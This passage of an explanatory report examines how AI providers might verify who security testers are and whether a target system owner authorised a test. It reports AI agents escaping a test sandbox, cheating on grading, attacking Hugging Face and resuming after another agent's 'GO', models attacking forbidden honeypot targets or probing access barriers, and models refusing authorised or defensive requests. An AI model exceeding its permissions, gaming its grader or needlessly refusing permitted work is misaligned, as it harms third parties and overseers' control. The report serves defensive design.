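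The user gained no extra access by being accepted as a developer in these experiments. Abbas and Xu also ran only one sequence of questions with each model, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would accept a user as a developer. The underlying mistake would still matter in security work, because a thief may know as much about the payment page as the hired tester does. Even expert answers to every question would not show that the shop had hired the person giving them.

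### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, and suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can help with other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

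This is the same comparison that produced the 666-to-1 figure, but without numbers. Claude would have to weigh the repairs and honest reports that an exploit for the payment page would enable against the thefts it would enable, and give the same answer to the maintainer, the tester and the thief.

A stated purpose can still matter, because it changes who is likely to have sent the message. In the constitution's example, a user asks about maximum doses of a medicine, and Claude can allow more latitude if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people also pretend to be doctors. If someone adds "I maintain this software" to the payment-page request, the likely senders are maintainers and people willing to pretend that they are, which excludes most curious bystanders but few thieves.

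The method is hard to apply because Claude has to guess what proportion of senders are malicious, and that proportion may change in response to its answers. A model known for writing exploits on request will attract more people who want to misuse them.

The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which no explanation from a user can lift. One covers cyber operations that are clearly intended to do harm and could cause substantial damage. This rule is of limited use against impostors because it applies only when the harmful intent is clear, and they pose as security testers to obscure their intent.

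The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to assume the best intentions and illustrated this with shoplifting. The model should refuse a user who asks for shoplifting tips, but if the user claims to own a small shop and asks which methods to look out for, it should describe them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could not check the claim and that a thief could use the answer, and it accepted that risk. The example works partly because a list of shoplifting methods is not very dangerous. Giving a working exploit to anyone who claims to own a website is much harder to justify.

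OpenAI later developed a way of training models that relies less on what the user claims. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes that a model should judge whether its answer would be safe, instead of deciding whether to obey or refuse the request. The model then answers a dual-use question as helpfully as the safety rules allow, often in general terms, without the details that would make the answer dangerous. For the payment page, the model might explain a flaw and how to repair it without writing the exploit. The thief then gains less from lying. The maintainer can repair her software, but she still has no exploit to test the repair with.

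### Whether to believe users by default

The best reason to believe users is that most are probably telling the truth, and some need help urgently. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team asked leading AI models to help reconstruct the attack, and some refused. According to *When the defenders got locked out*, a blog post onyxdigital drafted with Claude, Hugging Face's incident report names Claude Opus and Claude Fable as the models that refused.

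Refusing may also do little to stop attackers. The OALABS researchers argue that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models. Talos saw one attacker move to a version without safeguards after a model resisted, and that version did the work.

Distrusting users' claims of permission can also discourage honesty. If Campbell and colleagues are right that removing such a claim makes a refusal less likely, defenders will learn to leave it out. The provider would then know less about its honest users, and attackers would be no worse off.

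One argument against believing users by default is that it endangers people who never agreed to bear the risk so that testers could work faster. The 666-to-1 figure counts users, but one user broke into at least 14 companies, each of which may have had thousands of customers. Believing users by default also does nothing to filter out the most determined attackers, who are the least likely to be put off by having to lie.

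The argument that attackers will simply use another model is persuasive for tasks that a freely available model does well. It is much weaker when only the restricted model can find the flaw or build the exploit, since an attacker who has to use a less capable model may fail.

Providers can reasonably accept a user's stated purpose for explanations, repairs and routine checks, where a lie gains an attacker little. Before handing out working exploits or attacking live systems, they need evidence that an attacker cannot supply just by typing it.

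Models make better decisions when information about authorisation reaches them from outside the conversation. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of office tasks, such as sending a confidential file. The two requests in each pair were identical, but only one was authorised. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorised request and not the other. Without any information about authorisation, the models passed 5.8% of the pairs by luck, because they could not tell the two requests apart. They passed 49% when the surrounding software stated who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do.

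Even with reliable information about permission, the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests on average. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, even though the software had already indicated that the user was allowed to use it. An AI company could therefore confirm that the shop had hired its tester, and its model might still refuse to help her.

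## Identity: what documents and professional records establish

A thief can type "I'm a penetration tester" in a few seconds. He needs longer to produce a passport, a face that matches it and a security company with a public record, so a provider learns more from these than from the claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and that 90% of honest applicants pass the identity checks but only 10% of attackers do. The odds that someone who passes is malicious are then:

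1 to 999 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1 to 8,991

Applicants who merely claimed permission were slightly more likely to be malicious, whereas passing these checks cuts the odds of malice to a ninth. The checks would also turn away 99,900 honest people per million applications, or 111 for every attacker turned away. If half of attackers could pass, the odds of malice would fall only to 1 to 1,798. The value of a check therefore depends mostly on how many attackers can defeat it.

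### A passport and a live selfie

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists what an individual needs: an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone for taking a live selfie if asked. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and employee badges. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

In checks like this, software usually assesses whether the document is genuine, compares its photo with the selfie, and looks for signs that the selfie shows a live person rather than a photo, a mask or a synthetic video. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for all three tasks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally.

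The products did worst at spotting fake documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven products accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones. Only one product met both standards. The next most secure accepted nearly 5.7% of the fakes. At that rate, someone with ten different forgeries would have about a 44% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt were independent. Another product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones.

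Matching a face to a document worked better. Ten of 16 products met all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven products kept such errors acceptably low.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that four of 18 products that check for a live person met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. One of those four stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of genuine users. Most of the suppliers are anonymous, so these figures describe the market rather than Persona's product in particular.

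Software that replaces a person's face during live video is a newer problem. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) had six volunteers use such software to pose as other people while a checking system asked them to make random movements. The system passed two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. The study was too small for a reliable pass rate, but it suggests a good check can stop most attempts with current tools. The researchers advise companies to keep retesting, because a movement that exposes one face-swapping tool may be much less effective against another.

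A provider can make forged documents much harder to use by reading the chip in a modern passport. The chip holds a photo and other data signed by the issuing country, and software can check the signature, as *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains. Many driving licences have no such chip. The signature also shows only that the document is genuine, which doesn't help if the owner has lent it to someone else.

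### Renting somebody else's identity

North Korean workers have used other people's identities on a large scale to get remote technology jobs abroad. Two Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to help North Koreans get jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to five years in prison after selling stolen identities to North Koreans who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies.

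Other helpers have supplied their own identities, according to the Justice Department. This is harder to detect than identity theft, because the helper can show a genuine passport, take the selfie and then let someone else do the work. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a North Korean group that recruited a woman with no technical skills because she spoke English well enough to attend interviews, while others did the technical work.

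The Justice Department warns that some of these workers went on to steal data from their employers and extort them. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reported in September 2026 that the schemes were still spreading, with applicants using forged documents and AI tools to seek jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing.

These cases are imperfect evidence about AI companies, because the employers may never have compared a live selfie with an original passport. That check would have stopped some of the applicants who had only a stolen name, but not an accomplice who used his own face and passport.

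OpenAI also asks individual applicants to sign in with a physical security key, which they plug in or tap. This makes an account harder to steal, but an accomplice who shares their account can hand over the key too.

### Companies that look real

To verify an organisation, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, plus photo ID from the person applying. It also tells applicants to use an account with their organisation's email domain if they have one.

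A registration number shows that a company exists. In many countries anyone can register a company cheaply within days, and the details are public, so an impostor can also copy those of a genuine firm. Sending a message to the genuine firm's email domain partly guards against this, because only someone with a mailbox there can receive it, although an impostor can buy a domain that differs by a letter. Together, the registration and email checks give fairly good evidence that the applicant works for a particular company, but not that the company is honest.

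The criminal group FIN7 shows how easily a front company can look legitimate. According to US indictments, FIN7 stole more than 15 million payment card records from American businesses and recruited hackers through a sham company called Combi Security. The Justice Department's *Three Members of Notorious International Cybercrime Group “Fin7” in Custody* says that Combi's website offered penetration testing and listed several of the group's victims as clients. A provider that looked up those clients would have found real companies.

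After US prosecutors exposed Combi in 2018, FIN7 set up another sham company, Bastion Secure. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* describes an investigation by the research firm Gemini Advisory, whose source Bastion tried to recruit. Bastion's website was largely a copy of a genuine security company's. One of Bastion's four office addresses had belonged to a similarly named firm that had closed. Bastion also claimed an office in Hong Kong, but the city's company register had no record of it.

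Asking for a registration number would probably have exposed this version of Bastion. But this check would have been a modest obstacle for a group with FIN7's income, which could have registered a company and waited until it no longer looked new.

FIN7 advertised Bastion's jobs on ordinary recruitment sites at $800 to $1,200 a month, because honest specialists cost less than criminals who expect a share of the ransom. Gemini's source was given plausible practice tasks and then access to the network of a supposed client, with no contract or legal paperwork. The source was assigned to collect information about administrators, shared files and backups, which a ransomware gang needs before it attacks.

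The source grew suspicious, but a less experienced recruit might not have. Such a recruit would pass any identity check and could sincerely tell an AI model that she was a penetration tester working for a client. Only the lack of permission from that client would show that the job was not legitimate.

Other companies have had closer links to governments. The US Justice Department alleges that Mahak Rayan Afraz, an Iranian firm that purported to sell cybersecurity services, was a front for attacks on more than a dozen American companies and two government departments. It has also charged employees of Anxun Information Technology, an ostensibly private Chinese company, over hacking for China's police and intelligence services. A clean entry on a national register offers little reassurance if the company hacks for that country's government.

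### Professional records

Anthropic asks for more evidence from applicants to Red Team Access, the middle of its three access levels for security work. This level covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and only organisations can apply. An established testing firm needs one of the following in its own name: a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a listing as an organisation that assigns CVE numbers.

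A smaller firm without any of these must combine several weaker pieces of evidence. It must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

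| Evidence | What it establishes | What an impostor would need | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation by CREST, an industry body, or CHECK, a British government scheme | Outside assessors accepted the firm's testing | To pass the assessment or pose as a firm that has | Whether each employee is honest |
| Full FIRST membership | An international body of incident-response teams accepted the team | To win acceptance from people who do this work | Whether a particular attack has permission |
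| Recent CVE credit | The firm found and reported a real flaw | To find one flaw, possibly a minor one | What the firm does with the flaws it doesn't report |
| OSCP or a similar certificate | A named person passed an exam in hacking | To pass, or to recruit someone who has | Whether that person will do the work, and for whom |
| Redacted test report | Someone can write a professional report | A few hours and some knowledge of the format | Whether the test took place |
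| LinkedIn profile or screenshot | What the applicant wants others to believe | Minutes | Nearly everything |

The CVE credit looks like the easiest of the stronger items to obtain dishonestly, because an impostor can earn a real one. AI models have also made it easier to earn. If OpenAI's researchers can find hundreds of new flaws in the Linux kernel with a restricted model, a criminal can probably find a minor one in some neglected program with an ordinary model. The credit would be more useful if Anthropic considered how serious the flaw was and whether the firm had a longer history of reporting, since a few years of steady reports would be much harder for an impostor to produce than a single report.

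A redacted report has a different weakness, which is that testers remove the client's name to protect the client, and without the name Anthropic can't ask the client whether the test happened. A client reference is better if Anthropic finds the client's telephone number itself, for the same reason that a guard should not rely on the number in a tester's letter.

Anthropic says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot "usually isn't enough" and prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory or the issuer's own page. This is sensible because applicants write their own profiles but cannot normally edit the issuer's directory. Anthropic also requires the name on the evidence to match the person or organisation it is verifying.

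A matching name is useful evidence only if the identity check is reliable, though. Directories of accredited firms are public, so an impostor can pick a firm with an excellent record and apply in its name. The accreditation will be genuine, so Anthropic will have to rely on the email domain, company details and photo ID to find out that the applicant doesn't work there.

In-house red teams can also qualify. Among other things, they must confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. This confirmation is more relevant to authorisation than any certificate, but it is a promise about future tests and doesn't show that anyone has approved a particular one.

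### Real professionals who committed crimes

Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin had real jobs in security. Goldberg worked for Sygnia, which helps companies recover from cyberattacks, and Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for a firm called DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. In 2023 they and a third man, Angelo Martino, attacked several American organisations with ransomware from a gang called ALPHV BlackCat. They agreed to give the gang 20% of any ransom and got about $1.2 million from one victim. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty and were each sentenced to four years in prison in 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

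Martino was also a ransomware negotiator. BlackCat paid him to reveal how much his employer's clients were prepared to pay, so that it could demand more. He betrayed five clients this way and received 70 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. His employer hired Martin after the scheme had begun.

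Anthropic requires organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they carry out background checks. Such checks can reveal past convictions, but not crimes that investigators have yet to uncover.

Peter Williams had an even stronger record. According to Lawfare, he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and later became general manager of Trenchant. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* describes Trenchant as the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and previously unknown flaws. Over three years he stole eight components of exploits meant only for the US government and its allies, and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to the Russian government. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and he admitted that his thefts had cost his employer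 $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Williams could probably have produced any document an AI company asked for. His employer had also known him for years, and an AI company would not have that history with any applicant.

The figures reported for Britain's proposed legal defence imply that the country alone has about 75,000 security workers, so these four criminals don't suggest that security professionals are unusually dishonest. Their cases do show that certificates and job titles are evidence of skill and past trust, and that a skilled person who turns dishonest can do more damage.

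A record of honest reports has the same limitation. Anthropic tells applicants to make any bug-bounty profiles they submit publicly visible. If the claim is true, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed bounties from companies they had extorted would have had a real record to submit. According to Anthropic, the attacker also appeared to collect bounty submissions to help plan attacks. As an individual, this person could have applied only for Anthropic's lowest level, Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing or writing exploits.

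### Whether a real name deters

The best argument for identity checks is that they help providers respond to misuse and deter it, even if they don't detect criminals at sign-up. If a provider knows who a user is, it can ban the person and not just the account, and it can give the police a name. Some people who would misuse an anonymous account will not risk it under their own name.

Police can trace a suspect across borders once they know the suspect's name. The FBI tracked Goldberg through ten countries after he fled abroad. Authorities in Germany, Poland and Spain arrested three alleged leaders of FIN7 in 2018, two of them at the request of US officials.

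Goldberg and Williams committed their crimes even though their employers knew exactly who they were. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because people who considered a crime and decided against it do not appear in court records. But the two cases do suggest that being identified deters only people who expect someone to notice the crime and trace it to them. An AI company that verified its users but never looked for misuse would give them little reason to expect that.

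The main objection is that the most capable attackers may be beyond the reach of any court that would convict them. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. An officer who spies for his own government has no reason to fear arrest at home. US prosecutors have also indicted named Russians and two companies in St Petersburg over services for cybercriminals, according to the Justice Department, but an indictment does not ensure that the accused will appear in an American court.

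This objection is right about the officer, and a provider should not count on his passport to deter him, but it is less convincing about the people whose help he may need. If he cannot apply under his own name, he has to find a stolen identity, a front company or an accomplice in a country the provider trusts. Didenko and the Wangs were such accomplices to North Korea, and American courts sent all three to prison. Identity checks therefore make access harder to get and draw in people whom the police can catch, even when the attacker himself is safe, though a government willing to pay for a good front company will still get through.

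### Researchers who cannot show papers

A provider that demands more documents will also reject more honest people. Some will fail because the software makes a mistake, as it often did in the Homeland Security tests. Others will have nothing suitable to submit, such as refugees who have only temporary papers, which Anthropic does not accept. A talented 17-year-old is too young to apply to OpenAI as an individual.

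Professional records don't always reflect skill. A self-taught researcher may have found dozens of serious flaws without taking an exam, joining a firm or registering a company. She still cannot apply for the highest levels of access, because neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor OpenAI's Daybreak Red accepts applications from individuals. Williams, by contrast, would have had an employer, a title and a company email address.

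Requiring names to match can exclude people too. Many researchers publish under a pseudonym, and others have changed their legal name since they earned their credits or certificates. They would have to show a provider that both names are theirs, which may reveal something they have good reason to keep private.

Giving a legal name is dangerous for some people. Suppose a researcher studies the spyware that her government uses against journalists. Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and that Persona encrypts the images. But it also says it will disclose data when valid legal process requires it. She might reasonably decide that no AI model is worth that risk, particularly if she doesn't know which governments could make such a demand.

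A provider would learn more about a pseudonymous user's work from a long record under that pseudonym than from a passport. Because the record would take years to build and she would lose it if the provider banned her for misuse, it offers some of the accountability of a legal name, though it would not help the police find her.

As a compromise, a bounty platform or research institute that already knows a researcher could confirm to the AI provider that she is a real person with a good record, and withhold her name unless she caused harm. The provider would then have to trust the institution's checks, and a court might still order the institution to disclose her name.

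## Target and environment: can a provider tell whose system is involved?

Even if a provider knows who a researcher is, it still has to find out whose system she wants to attack. Internet companies already have good ways to check who controls a website or a cloud account. But the person who controls a system may not own it, and neither control nor ownership shows that a particular test is authorised.

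### Proving control of a website

Certificate authorities vouch for websites so that browsers can connect to them securely. Before an authority issues a certificate for a web address, it has to check that the applicant runs the site. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, 2019), also known as RFC 8555, sets out a standard way for software to do this.

The applicant's software holds a secret key, and the authority has the matching public key. The authority sends the applicant a long random string. The applicant then puts a file containing the string and a fingerprint of the public key at an agreed place on the website, and the authority fetches the file and checks it. The applicant can instead put a value calculated from the same information in the domain's DNS, the directory that links web addresses to machines. An old file won't pass, because the random string changes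 each time. The fingerprint ties the proof to one applicant, so nobody else can use it.

An AI company could copy this method with few changes, and some makers of security tools already use something similar. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a penetration-testing tool that attacks only domains the customer has verified. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes two ways to verify a domain, with a DNS record or with a file on the web server.

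Security companies sometimes claim too much for these checks. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* tells customers of its scanning tool that verification "proves that you own the domain and are authorized to run security tests". By contrast, an early draft of RFC 8555, from the internet standards body IETF, says that the certificate authority verifies only effective control of the web server or DNS, and does not try to establish who the applicant is in the real world.

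### Proving control of a cloud account

When approved customers run Claude through another company's cloud, Anthropic asks them for a different proof. An AWS customer enters the account's 12-digit number in Anthropic's verification portal and creates a role (a set of permissions that an outside party can use) in the account. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure customers identify their project or subscription and run commands that the portal supplies. Someone who knew only the account number could not complete these steps, so completing them is good evidence that the applicant has administrative rights in the account.

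The account details in the portal identify where Anthropic should switch on the approved access, but not which systems the customer will test. A tester could run Claude in her own firm's AWS account and use it to target a bank's server. She would pass the portal's check whether or not the bank had hired her.

Anthropic instead deals with targets through its terms. Approved access covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to use the model on customers' systems must apply separately for each service it offers, and explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. These details don't identify a particular customer's server or show that the customer agreed to a test, so Anthropic has to rely on the firm to get permission for each job.

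A cloud role could prove more than this. If the shop ran its website in a cloud account, it could create a role that let the AI company see which machines were in the account. The company could then check whether the address its model was about to attack belonged to one of them. AWS already does something similar for domains. If a customer registered the domain through the same AWS account, the tool can create the DNS record and verify the domain in one click.

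### When control is misleading

If the thief has already broken into the shop's web server, he can put a file on it as easily as the shop can, so he would pass the file check. If he then asked a model to help him get from the web server to the customer database, he would look more trustworthy than an honest stranger. AWS reasons that only domain owners and authorised administrators can create the file, but this holds only if nobody has broken into the server.

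The DNS check is somewhat harder for him, because many firms manage DNS through a separate account with its own password. A provider could ask for both proofs and announce the test to the shop's published contacts, which would give the shop a chance to object.

The hired tester has the opposite problem, because he has permission but no control. He has to ask the shop to create the file or DNS record. This is slower, but has the advantage of requiring someone at the shop to take part. If the record includes a fingerprint of the tester's key, it also links the shop to that particular tester. It still doesn't show what the shop agreed to. An employee might add the record because a stranger said it was for counting visitors.

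Authorised testers who cannot complete the check can open a support case with AWS and explain why they have permission. An AWS employee then has to judge their written claim.

A shop can truthfully prove that it controls its website even if fifty other firms keep theirs on the same server. RFC 8555 requires the certificate authority to fetch the verification file over an unencrypted connection, because many shared servers send encrypted requests to one particular customer by default, and that customer could otherwise pass the check for somebody else's website. This rule stops customers on the same server from impersonating each other, but it does not protect them if the shop's security test crashes the server.

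A domain can also cover machines that belong to different companies. When an AWS customer verifies a main domain by DNS record or file, the tool accepts all its sub-domains too. This is usually right, but a shop may well point its help pages at a server run by a customer-service company. Proof that the shop controls its domain would then seem to authorise an attack on that company's server.

Ownership of source code is even harder to verify, because code has no network address to check. Anthropic lets all its users look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but a file looks the same whether its owner or a thief sends it, and a thief can delete any copyright notice.

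A provider could compare the code with public collections of software. A match would show where the code came from, but not who had sent it. The provider could then ask the user to make a small change to the official copy, which normally only a maintainer can do. This would be good evidence that the user maintains the payment page, but the hired tester could not make the change, and neither could the many researchers who look for flaws in other people's open-source software. If someone had stolen private code, the provider would probably have nothing to compare it with.

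Even perfect proof that someone controls a target does not limit where they can use an exploit afterwards. If a thief develops an exploit against a copy of a shop's payment page on a rented server, he can truthfully prove that he controls the server, and the exploit will still work on every shop that runs the same version of the page.

### Signs of a practice environment

Security professionals spend much of their time attacking systems that are meant to be attacked. They train on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and in capture-the-flag exercises, where players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. A model could reasonably be less cautious in these environments if it could reliably distinguish them from real systems.

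The usual signs are easy to imitate:

| Sign | Why it suggests practice | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Private network addresses | Machines on the public internet do not use them | Companies use them for their internal machines, so an intruder inside a company sees them too |
| A flag to find | Real systems rarely contain one | The thief can invent a flag and mention it in his request |
| Made-up customer records | Practice systems often contain them | A real system may contain test records as well, and the thief can show the model only those |
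| A name such as "lab" or "test" | Testers label practice machines this way | Anyone can choose a name, and a company's real test server may be connected to its live systems |

The thief can route his connection through his own computer so that the shop's website appears to the model at a local address, much as it would in a lab. He may not need to change the website itself.

A provider can be more confident about a practice system it has set up itself, but mistakes happen there too. OpenAI (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic flaw, then found and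 used credentials to operate it.

The model seems to have classified the site as part of the exercise, and its instructions supported that conclusion. Its judgement of whether the target looked real did not catch the mistake, but a pre-attack check on who controlled the domain could have.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, because some of the AI agents involved recognised that they were probably going too far. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it through flaws in a service that supplied them with software, and went looking for help with their tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the intrusion was driven mainly by a research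 model that OpenAI used only internally, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents persisted. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the marking software would also check how they had got it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason.

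In its written reasoning, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still a way to reach the goal. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part.

The paused agent asked the right question but accepted the answer "GO" from an agent that had no right to permit an attack on Hugging Face. The shop's web designer likewise has no right to permit an attack on the payment page.

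The incident also shows that a provider may not know whose systems its own models are targeting. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, even though it was the provider, the user and the operator of the test environment. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach, but that monitoring was not running on these tests.

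### Training models to stay within scope

OpenAI has since begun rewarding models in training for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, not only for finishing it. It is also building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep to their original permissions even if they find a stray password.

OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives a model a very hard hacking task and places easier but forbidden targets in the systems around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

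Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no violations when it added safety instructions.

Astra's result is probably the better evidence that learning to respect boundaries carries over to new situations, because OpenAI did not build training exercises to match the test. GPT-6 Cyber's training, by contrast, included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace, quoted in Johnson (2026), *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. A low score on a test modelled on the same incident may therefore overstate how well the model would respect an unfamiliar boundary. OpenAI cautions that the version of the test it gave Astra covers only two planted services.

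Astra went beyond its assignment more often when the boundary was unclear. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, summarises an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute in which other models simulated the results of everything Astra did. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly forbade internet access.

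Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might have been more careful with real projects. This is only mildly reassuring, because the institute has seen other models declare that real systems were simulated and then act without permission. In cases chosen because violations were likely, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

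The institute had made the same omission in a real test in July. Its instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. They did not explain how the agents could use the live internet connection, although the institute had a clear boundary in mind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used another lab's exposed access token to look for a way in, and registered accounts with outside companies.

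An honest tester can considerably reduce the risk of an agent straying into other systems by stating the scope in full. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that stays "within the scope that researchers set", but a thief can set a scope too. If he lists fifty shops, a model that stays in scope will attack those fifty and no others. Scope training helps keep an honest tester's agent out of a card company's server, but it gives the provider no information about whether the listed shops agreed to be tested.

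### A permission that software can check

The system owner could supply that information directly by digitally signing a permission that software can read. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

Suppose the shop publishes its public key in its DNS records, which only someone in control of the domain should be able to do. It signs a short file that lists the two testers and their keys, the payment page and the server behind it, the permitted actions, and the dates 1 to 12 June. The testers load this file into their tool, the software that carries out the commands a model writes.

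On 5 June the model writes a command that would send an exploit to the payment page. Before running it, the tool checks the shop's signature, confirms that the tester's computer holds one of the named keys, and compares the address, type of action and date with the file. It also checks that the shop has not withdrawn its permission. Everything matches, so the tool runs the command. If the model tries to use a flaw to reach the card company's server, the tool blocks it because the address isn't in the file. On 20 June the tool blocks every command because the date is outside the period the file allows.

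The tool makes this decision, not the model. In the Hugging Face case, a message reading "GO" would have changed nothing, because the agent that posted it had no key. This matters because even well-trained models sometimes push past restrictions. In a separate, mostly low-stakes test, OpenAI found that Astra looked for a way around warnings and access barriers in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

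A signed file would cover the five parts of authorisation unequally:

| Part | What the tool could verify | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | The signature matches a key in the domain's DNS | Whether the signer had authority, or whether the hosting company also agreed |
| Tester | The user holds a named tester's key | Whether the tester has lent the key to a friend |
| Target | The address is in the file | Whether other firms' websites are on the same machine |
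| Permitted actions | The command belongs to a permitted type | What the command will actually do, since a routine test can crash an old server |
| Dates | The current date falls within the permitted period | Very little, if the tool's clock is reliable |

The system owner is the weakest of the five entries, and the other four depend on it. If the web designer manages the shop's DNS, he can publish a key and sign a technically valid permission that the shop never discussed. A signature also wouldn't have settled the dispute at the Iowa courthouse, where the state's court system had hired the testers but the sheriff denied that it had the authority to do so.

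The scheme also depends on where the tool runs. A dishonest tester could alter a tool on his own computer to skip the checks, or copy the exploit out of it and run it by hand. The provider could prevent tampering by running the tool on its own machines and sending every command from there. But many tests involve internal systems that outsiders cannot reach, and some clients would not want an AI company's machines inside their networks.

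### Existing proposals and bounty rules

Parts of this scheme already exist. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the standards websites use for login so that a person can give an AI agent a signed credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do. Other services could then check the credential before accepting the agent's requests.

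Issuing a credential to an agent works well when the person already has the right she is passing on, such as access to her own calendar. A penetration tester has no right to attack a shop until the shop gives him one. His credential would prove that the agent was working for him, but the provider would also need a credential from the shop to the tester to know that the work was permitted. If the shop hired a firm and the firm assigned the tester, the provider would have three links to check, and a mistake in any of them would invalidate the rest.

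Bug bounties would be easier to convert, because the owner has already published its permission and doesn't need to name each tester. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne let researchers download a programme's list of targets in a form that testing tools can read. Many websites also have a standard file called security.txt, which lists where to report flaws and can link to the site's rules, though these are usually written in ordinary prose.

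Software could enforce some of those rules if owners wrote them in a machine-readable format. A tool could block a forbidden scanner or limit how many customer records a researcher retrieves. Such a limit would have stopped the bounty hunter long before she downloaded ten thousand orders. A rule such as "stop once you have enough evidence" would be harder to enforce, because the amount of evidence needed depends on the flaw.

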